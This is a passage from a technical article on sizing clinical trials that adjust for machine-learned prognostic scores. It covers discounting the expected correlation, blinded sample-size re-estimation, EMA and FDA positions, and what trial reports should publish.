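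The EMA's committee welcomed the rules of thumb but did not adopt them as a method. It thought recalculating the sample size or power under varied assumptions was more informative than relying on "the two modifying parameters", λ and γ. It also warned that these parameters may not cover every assumption that matters, and told sponsors not to read them as a prescription that accounts for all uncertainties.

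In the consultation, Junfeng Wang, a researcher at Utrecht University, pointed out that the handbook's rules don't account for the size of the validation dataset, so a correlation from 80 patients gets the same λ as one from 800. The rules also don't account for the difference between registry patients, who receive no placebo, and patients in the placebo arm of a trial. Wang suggested using PROBAST, an established checklist for bias in prediction studies, to help set λ. The EMA agreed that all of this could be valuable, but it did not want to prescribe a quantitative method for choosing λ.

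The sample-size formula should use the Pearson correlation, because a linear regression removes a share of the variance equal to its square. Pfizer proposed using the Spearman rank correlation instead, since a score may have a curved relation to the outcome. But a score that ranks every patient perfectly can still have a Pearson correlation well below 1, and the Spearman correlation would then overstate the variance removed.

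### A threshold that measures overfitting

Before choosing λ, the statistician applies the handbook's check that the out-of-sample correlation is at least 90% of the training correlation. If the check fails, the statistician reduces λ or asks for another dataset.

The comparison detects overfitting, but a model that overfits can still be useful. Suppose a random forest with deep trees correlates at 0.95 with the outcomes of its training patients, because the trees nearly memorise them, and at 0.45 with the outcomes of new patients. A short linear formula correlates at 0.21 and 0.20. The forest keeps 47% of its training correlation and fails, while the formula keeps 95% and passes. Yet the forest would remove 20% of the variance in a trial and the formula 4%. Even if its correlation were multiplied by λ = 0.7, the forest would remove 10%.

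The threshold is also unreliable with validation sets of the usual size. If a model has a training correlation of 0.5 and does exactly as well on new patients, its measured correlation in a validation set of 200 would fall below the threshold of 0.45 by chance about 18% of the time. A model whose true correlation in new patients is only 0.40 would pass about 20% of the time.

Once a planner has an out-of-sample correlation, the training correlation adds little. A nested cross-validation estimate is a better comparison because it already removes the optimism from tuning. A large gap between that estimate and the out-of-sample correlation suggests that the training and test populations differ, and a similar difference may well recur in the target trial.

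### What a wrong correlation costs

The formulas already given make it easy to follow the committee's advice to vary the assumptions. Suppose the 400-participant trial has 90% power without adjustment and the planner measured a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the trial's actual power for four sample sizes and three possible values of the true correlation.

| Participants enrolled | Power if true ρ is 0.5 | Power if true ρ is 0.3 | Power if the score is worthless |
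|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (no discount) | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| 319 (λ = 0.9) | 92% | 86% | 83% |
| 375 (λ = 0.5) | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| 400 (no cut) | 96% | 92% | 90% |

At this correlation, a mistake is serious but does not ruin the trial. If the score turns out to be worthless, the chance of missing a drug that works doubles from 10% to 20%. Setting λ at 0.9 recovers only two or three percentage points of power, so it protects little against a serious failure of the model. The planner's estimate of σ matters just as much. If the correlation is 0.5 as expected but the standard deviation is 10% larger than planned, the trial with 300 participants has 84% power, the same as if the correlation had dropped to 0.3.

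The risk of an underpowered trial grows quickly with the correlation the planner assumes. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 would cut the sample from 400 participants to 144. If the true correlation is 0.6, which would be excellent for most diseases, the trial has 68% power, and if the score is worthless it has 49%. Applying λ = 0.9 raises the sample from 144 to 193. This is a much larger increase than the same factor gives at a correlation of 0.5, but the trial would still have only 61% power if the score were worthless.

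A total failure is unlikely if the regression also includes an ordinary covariate. Suppose that covariate is the baseline value of the outcome, and it correlates at 0.4 with the final value. The 300-participant trial then has about 86% power even if the score is worthless, because the covariate still removes 16% of the variance.

The same covariate also reduces the sponsor's possible gain from the score. Adjusting for it alone brings the trial down to 336 participants, and the score at its full correlation saves only 36 more. With λ = 0.9 the trial needs 319, a saving of 17. With λ = 0.8 the saving disappears, because the discounted correlation is 0.4, no better than the covariate's. A modest discount can therefore remove most or all of the score's advantage over ordinary ANCOVA. The handbook says that a single covariate may need no λ, but that a planner who combines several should consider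 giving them the same λ as the score. That seems fair, since fitted weights on several covariates can overfit too.

### Alternatives to a fixed discount

One response to Wang's objection is to replace λ by entering the lower limit of the correlation's confidence interval into the formula. The discount then shrinks as the number of validation patients grows. For a measured correlation of 0.5, the lower 95% limit is equivalent to a λ of 0.67 with 100 validation patients, 0.78 with 200 and 0.90 with 1,000. By this standard, the handbook's value for a single matching dataset is right only if the dataset contains about a thousand patients, and few placebo arms are that large.

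For the DHA trial, the lower limits on the correlation from the 345 matched patients would have been about 0.26 for the random forest and 0.34 for the deep-learning model. The trial's own results correspond to correlations of about 0.26 and 0.38. A planner using the lower limits would have enrolled about 374 people with the random forest or 356 with the deep-learning model, compared with the 361 and 343 that Unlearn.AI calculated with λ = 0.9. The limits account only for sampling error, not for differences in patients or treatment between the trial and the validation data, so they would have worked here partly by luck.

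A planner can also give each plausible correlation a probability and average the power over them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the true correlation is 0.5, a 30% chance that it is 0.3 and a 20% chance that the score is worthless. The average power with 300 participants is then 86%, and raising it to 90% takes about 341. This method makes the planner state how likely the score is to fail, but the result depends on probabilities that nobody can check before the trial.

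Averaging power over the uncertainty in the correlation also changes it little if that uncertainty is symmetrical. In the earlier example of six left-out studies, the average correlation was 0.39 and the prediction interval ran from 0.07 to 0.63. A planner who counted on 0.39 would enrol about 340 people, and the power averaged over the spread between studies would still be about 90%, because the chance of a better correlation offsets the chance of a worse one. If the target trial's correlation were 0.18, though, its power would be 86%. Sponsors run one trial at a time, so an acceptable average may not reassure them much.

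A planner can use the lowest correlation among the left-out studies, which requires no probabilities. In the six-study example, the lowest was 0.21, which leads to 382 participants, almost no saving. However, an additional study can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a developer who tests a model on twelve studies tends to get a bigger discount than one who tests it on three. A planner could instead choose a correlation that the next study is likely to exceed. Based on the six studies, the chance of a correlation above 0.30 was about three in four, and 0.30 leads to 364 participants.

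Some planners may prefer to first set the lowest power they would accept if the score failed completely. To keep at least 85% power in that case, the example trial needs 342 participants, whatever correlation the developers report. Wang similarly proposed capping the correlation used for planning at 0.6 or even 0.4, so that the trial would stay large enough to include a diverse group of patients. In the example trial, a cap of 0.6 sets a minimum of 256 participants, which would give 74% power with a worthless score, and a cap of 0.4 sets a minimum of 336, which would give 84%. The EMA agreed that a lower limit on the sample size could help but preferred not to prescribe a number. A cap has an advantage over λ because it limits the loss of power most when the planner claims a high correlation.

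The general variance formula in the *postcard* package makes a conservative assumption about how a patient's outcomes on the drug and on control are related. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes, the formula would call for 500 participants in a trial that needs 400 without any adjustment. But it makes no similar allowance for the model performing worse in the new study. The procedure assumes that the historical data accurately reflect that study, and if they don't, the power it calculates can still be too high.

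The simplest option is to enrol all 400 people and adjust for the score anyway. Siegfried and colleagues recommend this, and it has long been the usual practice with ordinary covariates. Schuler explains that the variance of an adjusted estimate depends on many features of the population that planners would have to guess, while the unadjusted calculation requires only the variance of the outcome and is conservative. Schuler considers the extra participants harmless for science but a large practical burden, since each one adds expense and time. In the example, if the correlation holds, 300 participants give 90% power and 400 give 96%. Where the only evidence for the score is internal, the extra hundred people are worth enrolling, because the trial is then the model's first external test.

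### What regulators accept

The EMA's committee accepts a smaller trial in principle if the sample size calculation is conservative about the uncertain assumptions and the resulting sample is large enough for the trial's other purposes. It also expects the sponsor to justify the score's advantage over adjusting for individual covariates.

Acceptance of the PROCOVA opinion does not carry over automatically to a particular trial. Statisticians at the European regulators assess case by case and entirely in writing, which makes general issues harder to discuss, according to notes of their May 2026 meeting with the European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry (EFSPI, 2026). A sponsor who cites the opinion will therefore still have to defend its own correlation and λ.

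The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits the same approach but leans towards the larger trial. Its 2023 guidance on covariate adjustment lets sponsors base the sample size on either an adjusted or an unadjusted analysis. Unlearn.AI asked the agency to review PROCOVA in a pilot programme for new drug-development tools, and the FDA declined because the guidance already covered the method. Fisher (2024), in *US FDA comments on Unlearn’s PROCOVA methodology*, reproduces the reply. The agency agreed that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA and said it may or may not be more precise than ordinary ANCOVA. It warned that a power calculation may be optimistic if the correlation in the trial differs from the one in external data. It called an unadjusted calculation "usually a good practice" because it helps prevent underpowered trials.

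In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA recommended more evidence of credibility for higher-risk AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs. A model's risk depends on how much the decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. By that reasoning, a score used only to add precision to a full-sized trial needs little evidence beyond a sound record of how it was built, but it needs much more if the sponsor uses it to enroll a quarter fewer participants.

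Regulators also worry about how to interpret a result that depends on the score. Brandt (2023), a statistician at Germany's drug regulator writing in a personal capacity, notes in *Covariate Adjustment* that not all proposals of this kind involve smaller trials. In Brandt's hypothetical example, a sponsor has a single pivotal trial and a black-box score that has passed only an internal holdout test. The drug's effect is clinically relevant, with a p-value of 0.01, when the analysis includes the score, but borderline, with a p-value of 0.08, when it doesn't. The sponsor argues that the drug should be approved because a poor covariate can only reduce the trial's power.

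Statistically the sponsor is right, at least for a linear model. But the awkward case in which only the adjusted result is significant will occur more often if the trial was sized on the score. In the example trial with 400 participants and a true correlation of 0.5, the adjusted analysis has 96% power and the unadjusted one 90%, so only the adjusted result is significant in at least 6% of such trials. With 300 participants the share is at least 10%, and with 144 participants and a correlation of 0.8 it is at least 41%. Assessors would then have to rely on the score in a large share of successful trials, and they will want to understand it. Brandt notes that some developers propose to keep their models confidential and give sponsors only the scores, but wants all stakeholders to understand the model and the public to be able to inspect it.

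### Other reasons to enrol more people

Requirements beyond the primary endpoint often limit how small a trial can be. The EMA's committee lists the safety database, additional endpoints and important subgroups as reasons a trial may need more participants than a calculation using the score gives.

A trial's ability to detect side effects depends on how many people take the drug, and a prognostic score cannot replace them. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 100, a treatment arm of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one case. The chance falls to 78% with an arm of 150 and to 51% with an arm of 72, which is half of the 144-person trial.

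A trial needs still more participants if it has co-primary endpoints, because the drug must succeed on all of them. The company's rule was to use the largest of the sample sizes calculated for the endpoints. The EMA's committee objected that this can leave too little power to succeed on all of them. If two endpoints each have 80% power and are independent, the chance of succeeding on both is 64%. Raising that chance back to 80% takes about 31% more participants, which would cancel nearly all of the saving from a score with a correlation of 0.5. Endpoints measured on the same patients are usually correlated, so the true increase is between zero and 31%.

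Subgroup estimates lose precision when a trial shrinks, and adjusting for the score may not make up for it. Suppose a third of the participants belong to a subgroup of special interest, where the score correlates with the outcome at only 0.3. If the trial is cut from 400 to 300 participants, the subgroup's confidence interval after adjustment will be about 10% wider than in the full trial without adjustment. The handbook recommends a separate power calculation if the drug may work differently in such a group, and it advises estimating the subgroup's effect from a regression on that subgroup alone.

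Dropout also complicates the calculation. Unlearn.AI divides the required sample size by the share of participants expected to stay, which the EMA's committee finds generally reasonable. But the committee said that excluding dropouts, as the company did when it re-analysed the DHA trial, "would not be acceptable for regulatory purposes". A correlation measured only in participants who finished a trial may therefore be the wrong one to discount, because the new trial's main analysis will also include patients who stopped treatment or left.

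## Checks during the trial and evidence from prospective use

Any discount on the correlation, such as λ, is a guess about patients not yet enrolled. Once the trial is running, the sponsor can replace the guess by measuring how closely the scores track the outcomes, without knowing who received the drug. Both this check and the final analysis depend on decisions that the sponsor has to write down beforehand.

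### What to fix before unblinding

Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues note that regulators want sponsors to name the covariates in the protocol or the statistical analysis plan before anyone unblinds the data. A prognostic score needs a more detailed entry than age or sex does, because each participant's score depends on many earlier choices.

The plan should identify the exact version of the model, including its weights, code and software libraries. For models that simulate a patient's course many times, such as Unlearn.AI's deep-learning models, the plan should also fix the number of simulations and the random seed. The sponsor can deposit the files with a third party before the first participant enrols.

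The plan should also say which visit supplies each input, in which units, and which value counts if a patient took a test twice. It needs a rule for filling in missing inputs, like the seven that the DHA trial lacked, using only baseline data and constants from the development data. If someone who knew the treatment codes filled the gaps in a way that raised the score by 2 points for a tenth of the treated participants, the average score in the treatment arm would rise by 0.2, and the estimated effect would move by 0.2 times the slope b. Whoever computes the scores should therefore receive a file without treatment codes or outcomes and return one number per participant.

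Finally, the plan specifies which covariates and stratification factors the regression includes alongside the score, and which analysis to run if the scores are unavailable. If the sponsor improves the model partway through the trial without using any of the trial's outcomes, the analysis remains valid, but the sample size will have been based on the earlier model's correlation with the outcome.

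### Re-estimating the residual variance without unblinding

When a trial's analysis adjusts for covariates, the number of participants it needs depends on the variance left after adjustment. Statisticians can estimate that variance partway through the trial from data pooled across the treatment arms. *Sample size calculation and blinded recalculation for analysis of covariance models* (Zimmermann, Kieser and Bathke, 2018) describes a procedure for several covariates, and *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025) refines it. The procedure can be used with a prognostic score in the model.

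1. Before the trial, fix the target effect δ, the significance level, the power, the number of outcomes that triggers the review (often half the planned total) and a maximum trial size.
2. When that many outcomes are in, compute the scores of those participants with the frozen model. Give a statistician their scores, covariates and outcomes, without the treatment codes.
3. Regress the outcome on the score and the other planned covariates, leaving out treatment, and calculate the residual variance.
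4. Subtract δ²/4. Because the regression leaves out treatment, the gap between the arms stays in the residuals, and with equal arms it adds a quarter of the squared effect to their variance.
5. Enter the result in the usual formula, n = 4 × variance × (z₁ + z₂)²/δ², and add about two participants as a correction for small samples.
6. Continue to that number, but never below the number already enrolled or above the maximum.

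Zimmermann and colleagues skip the fourth step because its effect is small, though this makes the trial slightly larger than necessary. Their version also allows arms of unequal size, while Kanata and colleagues' version requires equal arms.

The earlier trial needs 400 participants for 90% power without adjustment. If its outcome has a standard deviation of 8 points, the target effect is about 2.6 points. The planner assumes a correlation of 0.5, plans for 300 participants and reviews the data after 150 outcomes. If the correlation holds, the variance after the fourth step should be about 48, and the target stays at 300. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance should be about 58, and the target rises to 364. If the score does not correlate with the outcome, the variance should be about 64, and the target rises to its maximum of 400. Power would then be about 88% on average, compared with 80%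 if the sponsor had stayed at 300.

The review should report the residual variance and the correlation between score and outcome, which give almost no information about the drug's effect, and leave out the average score and average outcome. A true effect of 2.6 points adds 1.7 to a residual variance of 48, while the sampling error of that variance with 150 participants is about 5.6. Pooling the arms lowers the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.49. But if the model is well calibrated, the average outcome minus the average score should be about half the treatment effect, or 1.3 points here, with a standard error of about 0.6. Someone who saw both averages could therefore make a fair guess at whether the drug works.

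### How well blinded reviews perform

Kanata and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 simulated trials per setting and found no increase in type I error rate. One set of simulations imitated ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs in which an unadjusted analysis would need 132 participants for 80% power. With adjustment for baseline CD4 immune cell count alone, the recalculated sample size averaged 98 participants, with 81% power. With twelve covariates, power fell to 75% because half of a small trial provides too little data to estimate that many slopes, a problem that a single prognostic score avoids.

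However, the sample size recalculated at a single review can vary widely by chance. In the simulations with the CD4 count, it ranged from 66 to 186. In the 300-participant example, about 95% of reviews would give a size between 235 and 370 even if every planning assumption were correct. The reviews also introduce a small bias. When the drug looks weak by chance in the first half, the pooled variance is smaller and the trial stops sooner, before data from later participants can correct the estimate. In the simulations that imitated the HIV trial, this lowered the estimated effect by 1% to 2%.

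Maeda and Hattori (2026), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation accounting for uncertainty in mid-trial estimation*, warn that a review of few patients can still leave a trial underpowered, and propose using an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate. In the example, an upper 80% limit would raise the recalculated sample size from 300 to about 333 after 150 outcomes, or to about 363 after only 50. This is another discount, but it depends on the number of outcomes observed in the trial, not on a judgement about the model.

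Kanata and colleagues plan the trial at its unadjusted size and wait until the review to reduce it by the share of the variance that the covariates explain. When they applied the method to data from the HIV trial, adjusting for two covariates reduced the required sample size from 146 participants to 100, but adjusting for one weak covariate increased it to 158. A weak score could cause the same small increase.

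### Continuing until the estimate is precise enough

A trial can also stop at a set precision instead of a set number of people. Statisticians call the reciprocal of an estimate's variance its information. A trial with one final analysis reaches its planned power when

information = ((z₁ + z₂)/δ)²,

however many participants that takes. Van Lancker, Betz and Rosenblum (2022), in *Combining Covariate Adjustment with Group Sequential, Information Adaptive Designs*, recommend setting the maximum size as if adjustment brought no gain, then monitoring the information as outcomes arrive. At each check, the statistician multiplies the number of outcomes so far by the target information and divides by the current information. If 200 outcomes have given an information of 300 and the target is 582, the trial should need about 388.

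The target of 582 comes from MISTIE III, a trial of surgery for bleeding in the brain. Its planners wanted 88% power to detect a 13-point rise in the percentage of patients with a good recovery. Van Lancker and colleagues simulated trials by resampling MISTIE III participants.

| Design, with no interim analysis | Power | Average participants | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set precision, unadjusted | 88.4% | 571 | 1,876 |
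| Set precision, adjusted for baseline covariates | 87.3% | 433 | 1,509 |
| Fixed size of 498, unadjusted | 83.1% | 498 | 1,683 |
| Fixed size of 498, adjusted for baseline covariates | 91.1% | 498 | 1,682 |

The fixed-size unadjusted trial lost power because its planners expected 25% of control patients to recover well, but the simulated figure was 43%. The set-precision designs corrected for that mistake and for uncertainty about how useful the covariates would be. In simulations where the drug had no effect, adjustment cut the average trial size by 29%.

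The type I error rate in the set-precision designs was between 5.1% and 5.4%, slightly above the intended 5%. Van Lancker and colleagues suspect that monitoring with the treatment codes contributes to the excess. Such monitoring cannot explain much of the excess, since the rate in their fixed-size designs ranged from 4.9% to 5.7%, and a small-sample correction lowered the rate. The bigger practical concern is that the usual calculation of an adjusted effect's standard error requires the treatment codes, so a statistician outside the trial team has to do the monitoring.

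These simulations used ordinary covariates, but the results should carry over to a machine-learned score, because a frozen score enters the regression as one more baseline covariate. Under this design the trial's power no longer depends on λ, but the forecast of its cost and length still does. The sponsor must still be able to pay for the full unadjusted trial if the score fails.

### When the outcomes come too late

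Both methods need outcomes while the trial's size can still be changed. Suppose a trial enrols 20 people a month and measures its outcome after 18 months, as the DHA trial did. If the planned size is 300, recruitment ends in month 15, three months before the first outcome arrives. If it is 400, recruitment ends in month 20, with 40 outcomes known. With 40 patients, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.70, which is no better than the evidence the planner started with. MISTIE III measured its outcome after a year, but it enrolled only about 12 people a month, so recruitment lasted long enough for the early results to matter.

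Enlarging a closed trial requires reopening recruitment, and sites may no longer be available. Kanata and colleagues suggest using short-term outcomes for the review. If the model predicts every visit, as that of Ross and colleagues does, the statistician could check the correlation at six months, although a score that predicts well at six months may not do so at 18. The advance discount therefore remains the main protection in slow diseases such as Alzheimer's.

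Kanata and colleagues' method also does not cover missing, yes-or-no or time-to-event outcomes, but Van Lancker and colleagues' approach extends to them.

### Trials that have used a score

Few sponsors have reported how a machine-learned score performed in a new trial whose analysis plan included it from the start. Ratitch and Farjat (2025), two Bayer statisticians, observed in *Acceptability of prognostic score covariate adjustment and Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that prognostic scores seem underused, and asked regulators whether they would accept these scores in the main analysis of a pivotal trial. In recent talks and announcements, Biogen, Boehringer Ingelheim, Owkin and Unlearn.AI describe uses or plans for new trials, but none reports both the planned and the actual gain.

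Biogen comes closest to stating a plan for prospective use. Brown (2026), in *Prognostic Adjustment & Other Digital Twin Methods for Improving Trial Efficiency*, presents a score intended for the company's phase 2 and phase 3 Alzheimer's trials. Biogen trained it on about 1,550 patients who matched the entry criteria of its CELIA trial, then tested it on TANGO, a 650-person trial kept out of training. Compared with TANGO's standard adjustment, a combination of six learning methods would reduce the sample size by 19.7%, a lasso by 18.6%, and adding only the baseline ADAS-Cog score, a cognitive test, by 14.2%. The combination would therefore need only about 6% fewer patients than adding the ADAS-Cog score. Brown gives no result from a trial that has used the prognostic score.

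Unlearn.AI's evidence is also retrospective. In the MRCT Center webinar *AI Digital Twins and Synthetic Data* (2025), the company's Daniele Bertolini showed gains from eight re-analysed trials. The webinar also included a diagram of a score in a new randomized study with 15 people on placebo, but the diagram has no trial name or reported gain.

Boehringer Ingelheim's chief medical officer says in an interview, McKinsey's *Lykke Hinsch Gylvin on the cutting edge of clinical trial design*, that several of the company's studies use digital twins, which help keep placebo arms small. The interview excerpt on study design names no study and gives no figures. In October 2026, Boehringer Ingelheim (2026) announced a partnership with Microsoft to build a foundation for "Digital Patient Twins". The project begins with lung health and is still being tested for feasibility, according to Robinson (2026),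 in *Boehringer & Microsoft*. The plan is a statement of intent and also covers control arms made partly or wholly of existing patient data, which lack the protection that randomization gives to an adjusted analysis.

For cancer trials, the most advanced regulatory step is a letter of support from the EMA for two models by the AI biotechnology company Owkin. Owkin (2023) trained the models to predict survival from digitized tissue slides, one in patients with mesothelioma and the other in patients whose liver cancer had been removed. It tested both on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. In simulations, adding either model's score to the usual covariates lowered the required sample size by more than 10%. The EMA found it plausible that images carry prognostic information, but noted that the simulations assumed proportional hazards (a treatment effect that stays constant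 over time) and that technical differences between slides might bias the models. It encouraged Owkin to use the scores in future trials and do more prospective validation. A letter of support is weaker than the qualification opinion PROCOVA received, and Owkin says it will need more validation to get one.

### What a trial report should publish

A trial that used a prognostic score is the best test of that score, but readers can't tell how well the score performed from the usual report, which gives only one adjusted estimate and its confidence interval. This hypothetical trial of 300 participants shows why.

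| Quantity | Planned | Realised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the outcome | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Correlation of the score with the outcome | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of the baseline covariate with the outcome | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Standard error without adjustment | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Standard error with the baseline covariate | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Standard error with the covariate and the score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
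| Incremental variance reduction from the score | 10.7% | 4.3% |

The score delivered less than half of its predicted incremental gain. The final standard error is still exactly as planned, and the trial kept its power, because the outcomes varied less than expected. This can be seen only by comparing the three standard errors, calculated on the same participants.

The report should also give the correlation in each arm with its confidence interval. The same figures for the secondary endpoints would show how far the gain extends beyond the outcome the model was trained to predict. People planning later trials also need to know which outside dataset supplied the planned correlation, what λ the sponsor applied, how many participants had missing inputs, and what any blinded review found and changed. A company can publish all of this without disclosing the model.

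The sponsor should publish these numbers even if the drug fails, because a failed trial measures a score's correlation with the outcome as well as a successful one does. Seven of the eight trials that Unlearn.AI re-analysed had missed their primary endpoint.
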